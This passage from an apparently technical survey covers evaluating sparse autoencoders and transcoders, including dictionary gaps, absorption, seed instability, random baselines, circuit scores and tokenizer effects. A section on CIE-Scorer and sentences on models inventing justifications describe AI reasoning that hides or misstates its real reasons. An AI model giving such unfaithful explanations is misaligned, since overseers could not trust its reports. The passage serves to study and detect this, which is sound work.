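For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the ordinary average is 2, while the tilted loss with t = 2 is about 2.66. They found that large values of t improved coverage of rare concepts but somewhat reduced fine control over individual ones.

A second experiment tested whether specialized latents are useful. Muhamed and colleagues started with a classifier that relied on gender to tell professors from nurses, because it had been trained only on male professors and female nurses. Removing gender-related latents with specialized autoencoders raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 12.5%. However, they chose the latents using balanced data, which an evaluator may not have.

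### Dead latents and narrow dictionaries

Widening a dictionary adds fewer working latents than the increase in width suggests. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents.

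Some of the "dead" latents may just be rare. A latent that activates on average once per 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens.

When a dictionary has too few latents, it can lower its error by combining concepts that often occur together into one latent, which researchers call hedging. Shi and colleagues point out that the model itself may represent two correlated concepts as one, in which case the merged latent describes the model correctly. Their survey also covers a more direct test for omissions. Researchers identified latents in a larger dictionary that had no close counterpart in a smaller one, and adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by about 10%.

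### When a specific latent replaces a general one

Wider dictionaries can have the opposite problem, splitting one concept into several latents. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Such splits may follow distinctions that the model makes, but the loss can also favor splitting when the model makes no such distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe artificial data with exactly two underlying features, on which a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of penalties.

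Absorption is a related problem in which a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. Let the perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂ represent "starts with S" and the word "short". The activation is w₁ + w₂ for "short" and w₁ for other words starting with S. If the dictionary has one latent for each direction, both are active on "short", and their strengths add up to 2.

If the second latent's direction changes to w₁ + w₂ and the first latent's encoder subtracts w₂, the first latent is inactive on "short" and the second reproduces the whole activation. The reconstruction is still perfect, but a penalty on strengths alone falls from 2 to 1. With the factor ‖dᵢ‖ in the loss above, the penalty falls only to 1.41, because the new direction is longer. Both penalties therefore push training toward making the general latent inactive on words that have their own latent.

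Shi and colleagues report a case in the model Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words starting with S detected them well overall, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and 1 is perfect). It did not activate on "short", but a latent for that specific word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 units, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent.

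In a larger set of dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with width and sparsity. These rates depend on hand-set thresholds and come from a single task, first-letter spelling. Still, absorption is harder to notice than a missing latent because the general latent exists and its strongest examples look right.

### Too few active latents

A dictionary of the right width can still learn the wrong latents if too few may be active at once. Suppose only one latent may be active on an input, and two equally strong, perpendicular concepts occur together in 80% of the cases where it responds. In the other 20%, only the first concept is present. With no constant offset, a latent that points at the first concept leaves a squared error of 1 when both are present, or 0.8 on average. A latent halfway between them leaves no error when both are present and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.1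 on average. The halfway latent has the lower loss, although it represents neither concept.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that training with L0 set too low produces latents that mix features. They built artificial activations from five features, with two active on average. With L0 set to 2, the autoencoder recovered all five. When they started another autoencoder from the correct solution and trained it with L0 at 1.8, it moved away from that solution. The other features' latents acquired a positive amount of a feature that tended to occur with them, and a negative amount of one that tended to occur without them. Similarly, in a language model, a latent for French poetry could contain a small negative amount of Harry Potter.

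A repeat of the test used 50 features, 11 of them active on average. When L0, the number of active latents, was 5, every latent mixed features. At an L0 of 18, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct. The dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. A researcher who chose between the two by reconstruction at a given sparsity, as is common, would reject the correct one. Starting with too low an L0 was also hard to undo. An autoencoder whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents.

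In a real model nobody knows the correct L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose looking at the dictionary itself. If many latents contain traces of the same features, their directions overlap, which raises

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents.

In the artificial data, this measure was lowest at the correct setting. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. The latents were also most useful for detecting known concepts at an L0 of around 200. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

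The measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range of values. There may be no single correct value, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that the same value can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

### Concepts that are not single directions

All of these examples represent a concept as one direction, but some models arrange the days of the week or the months in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighboring days are about 51 degrees apart, so a latent that points at Wednesday captures only 39% of Thursday's variance.

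Shi and colleagues review tests of five autoencoder designs on Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionaries covered curved shapes like this one with many overlapping latents. Most dictionaries represented calendar years with some latents for particular decades and others for particular last digits. The name of one such latent describes only a small part of the shape, so an evaluator would need to find the whole group to see the concept. Researchers still disagree about whether such a circle is one concept, since a dozen ordinary features that tend to occur together can also produce a circle.

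Sparse dictionaries also do poorly with information that is present on nearly every token. A latent for it would almost always incur the sparsity penalty, so training may leave the information in the reconstruction error.

### What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error, e = a − â, is the difference between an activation a and the autoencoder's reconstruction â. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured how much of this error a linear formula can predict from the activation. They used 150,000 activations to find the matrix B that makes Ba closest to e, then tested it on another 97,000. If a dictionary has no latent for a concept, the concept's contribution stays in the error along a fixed direction, which a linear formula can often detect. High predictability therefore suggests that the dictionary is missing concepts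 it could in principle learn.

Engels and colleagues say that about half of the error vector can be predicted, but the share ranged from 15% to 72% across individual autoencoders on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. It was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents. The size of the error was easier to predict, and the predictions explained 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length.

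The "about half" score is an average of R² over the coordinates of the vector, as Shi and colleagues point out, so it can differ from the share of total variance predicted. Suppose an error vector has two coordinates with variances of 9 and 1, and the formula predicts 20% of the variance in the first and 80% in the second. The average is 50%, but the formula predicts only 26% of the total variance.

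The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant as dictionaries became wider, at a fixed number of active latents, in the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part separately, the one for the unpredictable part left slightly more of the variance unexplained (59%, compared with 54% for the predictable part), and its latents were harder to interpret. When they ran the model on reconstructions, both parts made its predictions worse, each in proportion to its size.

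Larger sparse autoencoders mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. An evaluator can therefore save compute by using a small autoencoder to find the passages where a large one is likely to be least reliable.

### Four numbers called "dark matter"

Researchers call what a dictionary leaves unexplained "dark matter", but the September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues found that the published figures for it measure different things.

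| What the figure measures | Model | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | At least 65% explained at each of three widths |
| Variance of the activations | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Unexplained share fitted as 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317) |
| Influence along paths through the model | An 18-layer language model | 39% passes through reconstruction errors |
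| Prompts with a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About a quarter of the prompts tried |

The first row comes from Templeton and colleagues and the second from Engels and colleagues. By the fitted formula, widening a dictionary from 16,384 to about a million latents reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. An unlimited dictionary would still leave 18.6% unexplained, but this extrapolates beyond any width tested.

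The last two rows come from 2025 reports on circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a model with latents and maps how the latents influence one another. The figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku is based on the researchers' own judgment of their explanations, and they say it is hard to quantify precisely.

The 39% depends partly on how long the paths are. With an earlier method on the same model, 63% of the influence passed through errors, but its paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the newer one. If every step had a 20% chance of leading to an error, 56% of the longer paths would include an error, compared with 40% of the shorter ones. Much of the improvement could therefore come from shorter paths rather than better explanations of each step. A separate score, which counts single connections instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

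### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so even "shared" latents may capture only half of each other's variance.

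By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia 160M, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. An evaluator who had trained an autoencoder only with another seed might have concluded that the model doesn't represent this concept.

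Agreement between seeds fell with more latents or more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with a penalty on activation strengths, like the one at the start of this section, agreed more than TopK ones. In one study that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of the latents in a small dictionary of 3,072 had a match under another seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and studied a different model.

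The unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of words. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

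The space that the unstable latents covered together reappeared, although individual latents rarely did. Suppose one run learns three perpendicular latents, and another learns a latent that points equally towards all three. That latent's cosine similarity with each is 0.58, so it has no match, although it lies entirely within the space the three cover. In such cases the two runs hold the same information but divide it differently, so comparing them latent by latent exaggerates what either one has missed.

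### Do wider dictionaries settle on the same concepts?

Sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds can learn different features, so some researchers doubt that models have a definite set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a very large fixed set. They prove that if these features occur in enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs.

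Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atomic feature, so the more useful result concerns what a small one recovers. Let pᵢ be how often feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these frequencies for all features beyond the m most common. A nearly optimal dictionary of m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where C is a constant, provided that the number of active latents is right and no two features always occur together. Common features therefore come first, and a wider dictionary adds rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the width, although dictionaries in simulations recovered many more.

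Peng and colleagues derive three predictions and test them on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They train TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents.

- Latents in a small dictionary should reappear in all larger ones. Of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096, 72.6% for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents. Between 26% and 59% matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components, a standard alternative.
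- Very wide dictionaries should contain both general and specific concepts. For word beginnings, places and species, detection was best on average at the two largest widths.

The third prediction implies that splitting can reverse. Suppose a dictionary has room for only one latent about pets. That latent will point mostly at "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat", and be active on both dogs and cats. With room for two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With room for three, a general "pet" latent can return alongside separate "dog" and "cat" latents. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in latents for words that begin with "a". The table shows, for each beginning, the percentage of words on which the general "a" latent was active.

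| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest. This is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's claim that too tight a limit on active latents distorts them. It also suggests that absorption may increase with width partly because of such limits.

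The theory is also compatible with the disagreement between seeds. The 72.6% is about 3,000 latents, little more than 2% of the largest dictionary, so a stable core of common concepts can exist even if most of a wide dictionary's rare latents change from run to run. However, agreement between dictionaries does not show that the model uses those concepts, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the predictions on the internal activations of models that generate text.

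## How should a score computed through a sparse autoencoder be read?

A score computed through a sparse autoencoder depends on both the dictionary and the model, so either can cause a low value. Suppose a model explains every answer completely and accurately, but the evaluator's dictionary lacks some of the model's concepts. The usual scores would all fall short of their best values. They also wouldn't measure the quality of the explanations, because their formulas don't use the explanations.

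### What the scores compare

Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A score of 80% means that the dictionary reproduces 80% of that variance. It doesn't measure whether the model's explanations are honest or invented.

A second score tests behavior. The evaluator runs the model on the reconstruction in place of the activation and measures how much worse it predicts text:

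loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstruction) / (L_ablated − L_original).

L_ablated is the loss after wiping out the activation. Some researchers set the activation to zero (zero ablation) and others set it to its average (mean ablation), and Shi and colleagues warn that the two versions are not comparable. For the same model and dictionary, if the original loss is 2 and the loss on the reconstruction is 2.5, a zero-ablation loss of 12 gives a score of 95%, while a mean-ablation loss of 7 gives 90%.

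Other scores apply to a circuit, a small set of components that together produce some behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the standard formulas. Let m measure the behavior, for instance how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, R is the model with only the circuit set to its average, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. Then, averaging m over examples,

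circuit faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

circuit completeness = (m(R) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Unlike in earlier sections, both terms here compare a circuit with a model, and a low completeness score is good. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit alone gives 3, the rest alone gives 1 and ∅ gives 0, then faithfulness is 0.75 and completeness is 0.25. The quarter of the preference that the circuit misses may pass through the reconstruction error, in which case the gap is not due to concealment by the model.

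Evaluators can raise faithfulness by adding the reconstruction error to the circuit as its own node, but nobody can interpret that node. In one study that Shi and colleagues review, circuits of about 100 latents explained most of a small model's subject-verb agreement, but the circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes from the model's running sum of layer outputs severely disrupted the model.

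### Exact by construction

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every layer's MLP (the part that processes each token separately) with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder predicts each MLP's output from latents at that layer and earlier ones. With all its MLPs replaced, an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

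For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then add error nodes that correct the transcoder's errors, and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The result matches the original model exactly. They point out that it could still use a different mechanism, so they also change individual latents in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph. They generally did, with some deviations.

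The replacement score from the previous section is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. Suppose the output receives 60% of its influence from a latent and 40% from an error node, and the latent receives 70% of its influence from words in the prompt and 30% from another error node. The score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so the graph cannot show which words caused them. If a model's stated reason did decide its output but no latent represents that reason, the graph may contain it only as part of an error node.

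Frozen attention hides other influences. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word acts mainly by directing attention, which their method does not explain. An evaluator could mistake this gap, too, for a false statement about what mattered.

### From reconstruction error to output error

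Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a limit on how far a bad reconstruction can change the output. Let g be the part of the model that turns the activation a into an output, and â the reconstruction. Reconstruction error is the root-mean-square length of a − â, and fidelity error is the root-mean-square difference between g(a) and g(â). Then

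model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

L is the Lipschitz constant of g, a limit on how much g can magnify a difference between two activations. The right-hand inequality follows from applying that limit to each input and averaging. Model completeness error is the lowest error that any function of the latents could achieve. It cannot exceed fidelity error, because decoding the latents and applying g is one such function.

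For g(a) = 3a₁ + 4a₂, L = √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the reconstruction always differs from a by a vector of length 0.2, the fidelity error is at most 5 × 0.2 = 1. A difference of (0.12, 0.16) changes the output by exactly 1, while a difference of (0.16, −0.12), which has the same length, changes it by 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

Real errors tend to be closer to the second case. In the image classifier ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues found a fidelity error of about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth of it one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that barely affected the output. At the earlier stage, errors at different places in the image also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them. For a language model the bound could be far looser, because multiplying the constants for each layer gives a valid constant for several layers together.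 For example, ten layers that can each double a difference give L = 1,024.

A small bound also limits only the average error. An output error of 10 on one input in 10,000, with no error on the rest, gives a fidelity error of 0.1. Dictionaries tend to lack rare concepts, and these gaps can therefore cause large errors on individual inputs without much effect on the score.

Explained variance also doesn't show whether the dictionary kept the parts that affect the model's behavior. One dictionary in the survey by Shi and colleagues used 593 latents for a direction that had no effect on behavior after the first token. In another study they cite, researchers isolated a component that made up 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector. Swapping it for the same component of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest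 of the vector did so in 5%. In principle, a dictionary could reproduce over 90% of such a vector's variance and still lose most of its influence on the output.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) had already objected in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that reconstruction error is only a proxy for faithfulness. Without a known conversion into prediction error, nobody can tell whether a given reconstruction error is large. They accept output measures such as cross-entropy for ranking dictionaries, but not as an absolute measure of faithfulness. The later theorem supplies only part of the conversion, an upper limit on prediction error.

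Their alternative predicts the model's outputs directly from a weighted sum of the concept strengths. On an image classifier, a sparse autoencoder with five active latents gave the same top class as the model 99.2% of the time, but assigned 19.5% of the probability to the wrong classes on average. On a model that estimates people's ages, the prediction was off by 3.67 years, an error that can be interpreted without comparing it to another dictionary's. The method works only at a model's final layer, and it measures the explanation built from the dictionary rather than the model's self-reports.

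### The same question without the dictionary

Latents are computed from the activation, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about a concept than the activation does, but they could make the concept easier to read. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, by training some classifiers on activations of Gemma-2-9B and others on the latents. According to Shi and colleagues, the classifiers trained on latents did better on some datasets but worse on average, even when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled, or when the test data differed from the training data. Combining both kinds of classifier did not consistently improve on combining only those trained on activations.

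In a chess experiment in the same survey, researchers trained a model on records of games and tested whether single dictionary latents could identify properties of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, while linear probes on the same model's activations scored 0.98. An evaluator with only the dictionary would badly underestimate what the model represents. However, the dictionary was not the cause of every low score, because the probes also did worse on six of 15 strategic concepts, the same six on which the dictionaries did worst.

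Some of the disadvantage comes from how evaluators choose latents. In a benchmark for steering (changing a model's behavior by editing its activations), latents did much worse than prompting or fine-tuning. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose the latents with labeled examples instead of automatic descriptions, the latents came close to one of the fine-tuning methods, though not to prompting.

Circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's latents can be compared with circuits built from neurons, which are the model's own units and need no reconstruction. Earlier work had found that neuron circuits were much larger than latent circuits. Arora and colleagues traced this partly to where researchers had measured the neurons. Measuring inside the MLP, before it mixes its neurons into an output, made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect,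 about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, so latent circuits no longer had a size advantage.

The sentences in that test followed four simple templates, with 40 held-out pairs for each. Small neuron circuits may be harder to find when behavior is less regular, and a neuron that responds to several concepts is still hard to name. But an evaluator who finds a stated reason in the neurons and not in the latents has good evidence that the dictionary failed to capture it.

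### Scores that random dictionaries also reach

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. One version fixed the directions of the latents, and another fixed the encoder weights that determine when each latent responds. A third let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

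| Score | Fully trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Concept detection from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's concepts. The baselines are not completely random, since their unfrozen parts still learn. Even the third version lets a direction change considerably. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a concept perpendicular to that starting point.

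Training matters more on other tests. Shi and colleagues note that the gap widened to between 3.0% and 7.9% of the trained score when classifiers could use five latents. On a task that required controlling a known circuit with a few edits, a dictionary with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. The editing result in the table is also less general than it looks, because the trained and random versions both scored near 0.5 at two other sites.

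Descriptions of latents need a similar check. In a 2021 experiment covered by the survey, people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a coordinate of a language model, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A convincing description can therefore result from how similar sentences cluster in the model, even if the direction is not one of the model's concepts.

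Some metrics instead penalize good dictionaries. In a 2026 audit, one common score ranked a dictionary built from the true features, with their exact strengths, below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that an untrained autoencoder scored higher than trained ones on CKNNA, a measure of whether two representations place the same items close together. The paper's own matching scores, however, were lower for untrained autoencoders than for trained ones.

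A dictionary can also do well without any training of its own. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built one from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its final activation into scores for words. On four text classification datasets, this dictionary kept 92–100% of a trained autoencoder's accuracy above chance. Because the matrix comes from the trained model, the comparison tests what the autoencoder's training adds, which was little for such broad categories.

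### A detector that compares text with circuits

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoder latents to judge individual chains of thought. Its detector, CIE-Scorer, builds on *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph*, which trained a classifier to recognize incorrect reasoning steps from the shape of their circuits.

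Tracing every token of a long chain takes too much memory, so CIE-Scorer first selects a few tokens in each sentence. It gives priority to tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence or the model's later predictions. It then traces a circuit back from the last selected token, and a small neural network compresses the circuit into a vector. Averaging the model's layer 15 activations over the sentence's tokens gives a second vector.

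The detector arranges each set of vectors as a graph, with links between successive sentences and between similar ones. Its score s is the smallest mismatch between the two graphs over all ways of pairing their sentences, counting differences in both the vectors and the links. Training uses chains that people have labeled:

loss = s for a faithful chain

loss = max(0, margin − s) for an unfaithful chain.

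Training therefore pulls the two graphs together for faithful chains and pushes them at least a set margin apart for unfaithful ones. On reasoning by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the detector classified 69% of chains correctly on a logic dataset and 77–78% on three others. A language model acting as judge was correct on 53–74%. The improvement on the logic dataset was much smaller when measured by F1 (60.8 against 59.4). Removing the network that encodes the circuits lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points, so the circuits contribute to the detector's performance.

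A concept missing from the dictionary could make a faithful sentence look unfaithful. Suppose a chain correctly says that a drug interacts with grapefruit, but the transcoder has no latent for that interaction. The layer-15 activations can still carry the concept, but the circuit cannot show it. The graph Shen and colleagues describe contains input words, latents and outputs but no error nodes, so it does not indicate that anything is missing. The mismatch would then tend to rise.

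Training can offset this for concepts that are often missing from faithful chains, because the detector learns to keep the mismatch small in those cases. It gets no such training on a rare concept that first appears after deployment. Missing latents can also cause the opposite mistake, because a circuit with no latent for the model's real reason lacks the evidence that would expose a false explanation. The main ablations don't measure either effect, since they vary the token selection, the links and the encoder but keep the same dictionary.

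The detector's results when transferred between subjects are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. A version trained on biology questions worked as well on the logic dataset as one trained on that dataset, but most transfers involving mathematics kept less than half of the F1 score. Mathematical chains may be unfaithful in different ways, or the dictionary may cover them differently.

Even with a perfect dictionary, the circuits would show how the model came to write particular words in each sentence, which may differ from how it chose its answer. A model that invents a justification also computes every word of it. People labeled the chains by visible signs, so an accuracy of 78% measures agreement with their judgments.

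### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the disappointing results concern tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting mentions of dogs. They consider sparse autoencoders more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on a headline. An autoencoder's dictionary offers thousands of candidate concepts without the labels that a probe needs for each one. The paper does not claim that the tools are useless for known concepts, and it cites newer positive results there.

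This division suits oversight because evaluators can check a discovery by other means. An evaluator who finds a latent for an applicant's religion in a loan model can then run the paired-application test described earlier. An evaluator who finds no such latent has learned little.

Shi and colleagues describe a successful use of this kind, on a gender-biased profession classifier like the one in the previous section. A person read the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, while removing 55 random latents left it at 24.4%. The person found the problem without balanced data, but measuring the improvement required them.

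### Controls

Suppose an evaluator checks whether 100 concepts stated in chains of thought are active inside the model. The autoencoder's dictionary has working latents for 60 of them and detects 51, so the raw score is 51%. Probes on the raw activations detect 34 of the 40 concepts that have no latent. So at least 85 of the 100 concepts were present in the model, and 34 of the 49 apparent failures came from latents missing from the dictionary. The probes need their own baseline, and they can show that a concept is present but not that the answer depended on it.

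A random dictionary gives the baseline for the learned dictionary's score. If a version with frozen random directions, trained and scored in the same way, detects 45 of the 60 covered concepts and the learned dictionary detects 51, learning the directions added only 6 of a possible 15 detections.

When a test edits latents, the evaluator should add the original reconstruction error back after each edit. Suppose the model gives an answer a probability of 80%, which falls to 60% when the reconstruction replaces the original activation and to 55% when the evaluator also removes a latent. Comparing the first and last figures would credit the latent with 25 points, although 20 of them come from the reconstruction. With the error restored, the edit is the only change to the activation. The evaluator can also probe the error for the stated concept. If the probe succeeds, the dictionary missed some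 of the information about that concept.

The evaluator can also restrict the score to covered concepts, which here gives 51/60, or 85%. The evaluator has to determine coverage using separate texts in which the concept is known to matter to the model. If every latent that is inactive in the chains under test is instead treated as missing from the dictionary, inactivity can never count against the model. The restricted score also leaves out the rare concepts that dictionaries tend to lack, so the evaluator should report it with the share of concepts covered, here 60%.

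## Which evaluation results come from the tokenizer?

Most tokenizers preserve the whole text, so evaluators usually can't attribute a wrong answer to lost information, as they can when a vision encoder drops a detail. But a tokenizer can make some facts, such as the letters in a word, harder for a model to identify. It can also change a score without changing what the model knows, because evaluators compute many scores from tokens.

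### One word, seven merges

Suppose a byte-pair encoding tokenizer, described in the opening section, has learned the seven merges below. It then tokenizes "strawberry" in these steps.

| Merge | Result |
|---|---|
| (start) | s t r a w b e r r y |
| e + r | s t r a w b er r y |
| s + t | st r a w b er r y |
| r + a | st ra w b er r y |
| ra + w | st raw b er r y |
| b + er | st raw ber r y |
| r + y | st raw ber ry |
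| ber + ry | st raw berry |

The model receives "strawberry" as three numbers, which are the positions of "st", "raw" and "berry" in its vocabulary. Those numbers don't show that the word has three r's. To count the r's, the model must have learned that "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two.

Anyone with the vocabulary can turn the three numbers back into the word. By the data-processing inequality, the tokens therefore carry exactly as much information about any fact as the text does:

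I(T; tokens) = I(T; text).

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, say that a reversible tokenizer keeps total entropy the same and only changes how many units share it. So the strict ceiling for a question about letters is the same as if the model read letters. Usable information, which depends on what the model has learned to extract, can be much lower.

### When text does get lost

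Some tokenizers are not reversible. The one built for T5, an older Google model, cannot represent curly braces (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2026), so T5 models are poorly suited to many programming languages. If a tokenizer replaces both braces with the same unknown-token symbol and the surrounding text gives no clue, no later component can tell an opening brace from a closing one with better than 50% accuracy. Many tokenizers avoid this with byte fallback, which keeps all 256 possible bytes in the vocabulary.

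Normalization, which rewrites characters before the merges begin, can also discard information. The tokenizer of the multilingual model XGLM turns decorative Unicode letters into plain ones. On questions rewritten in such letters, the 14 models in *TokSuite* lost 53% of their accuracy on average, but the one with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11%. Discarding the decoration raised that model's score, but the model can't distinguish decorated text from plain text or produce decorative letters.

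Evaluators can encode and decode a sample of text to check whether the tokenizer loses information. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) provides software that reports how many texts come back unchanged and how many characters differ.

### Counting letters and locating them

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) tested seven language models on questions about the letters in 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters. The prompt allowed only a final number, so the models could not spell out the word before answering.

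| Task | GPT-4o (%) | Average of seven models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 89.5 | 77.3 |
| Count the different letters | 65.5 | 48.0 |
| Find a letter's first position | 64.7 | 43.6 |
| Find a letter's last position | 63.1 | 32.4 |

Counting how often one letter occurs in a word may look easier than it is because a model can score well without counting. Seven of the eight different letters in "strawberry" occur once, so a model that always answered "one" would be right about seven of them. Mistral-7B scored 72% on this task and only 16% to 31% on the others, which would fit such a habit. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) observed the habit directly in Gemma and Qwen models, which nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, on its letter-counting test and scored little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

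The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with whether models counted a single letter correctly (−0.05 on average). For locating letters, the length of the token containing the letter mattered more. To find the last r in "st|raw|berry", a model needs the combined length of the first two tokens (five letters) and the number of letters before that r in "berry" (three). For GPT-4o, the correlation with correctly finding a letter's last position was −0.26 for token length and −0.18 for word length. A correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in correctness.

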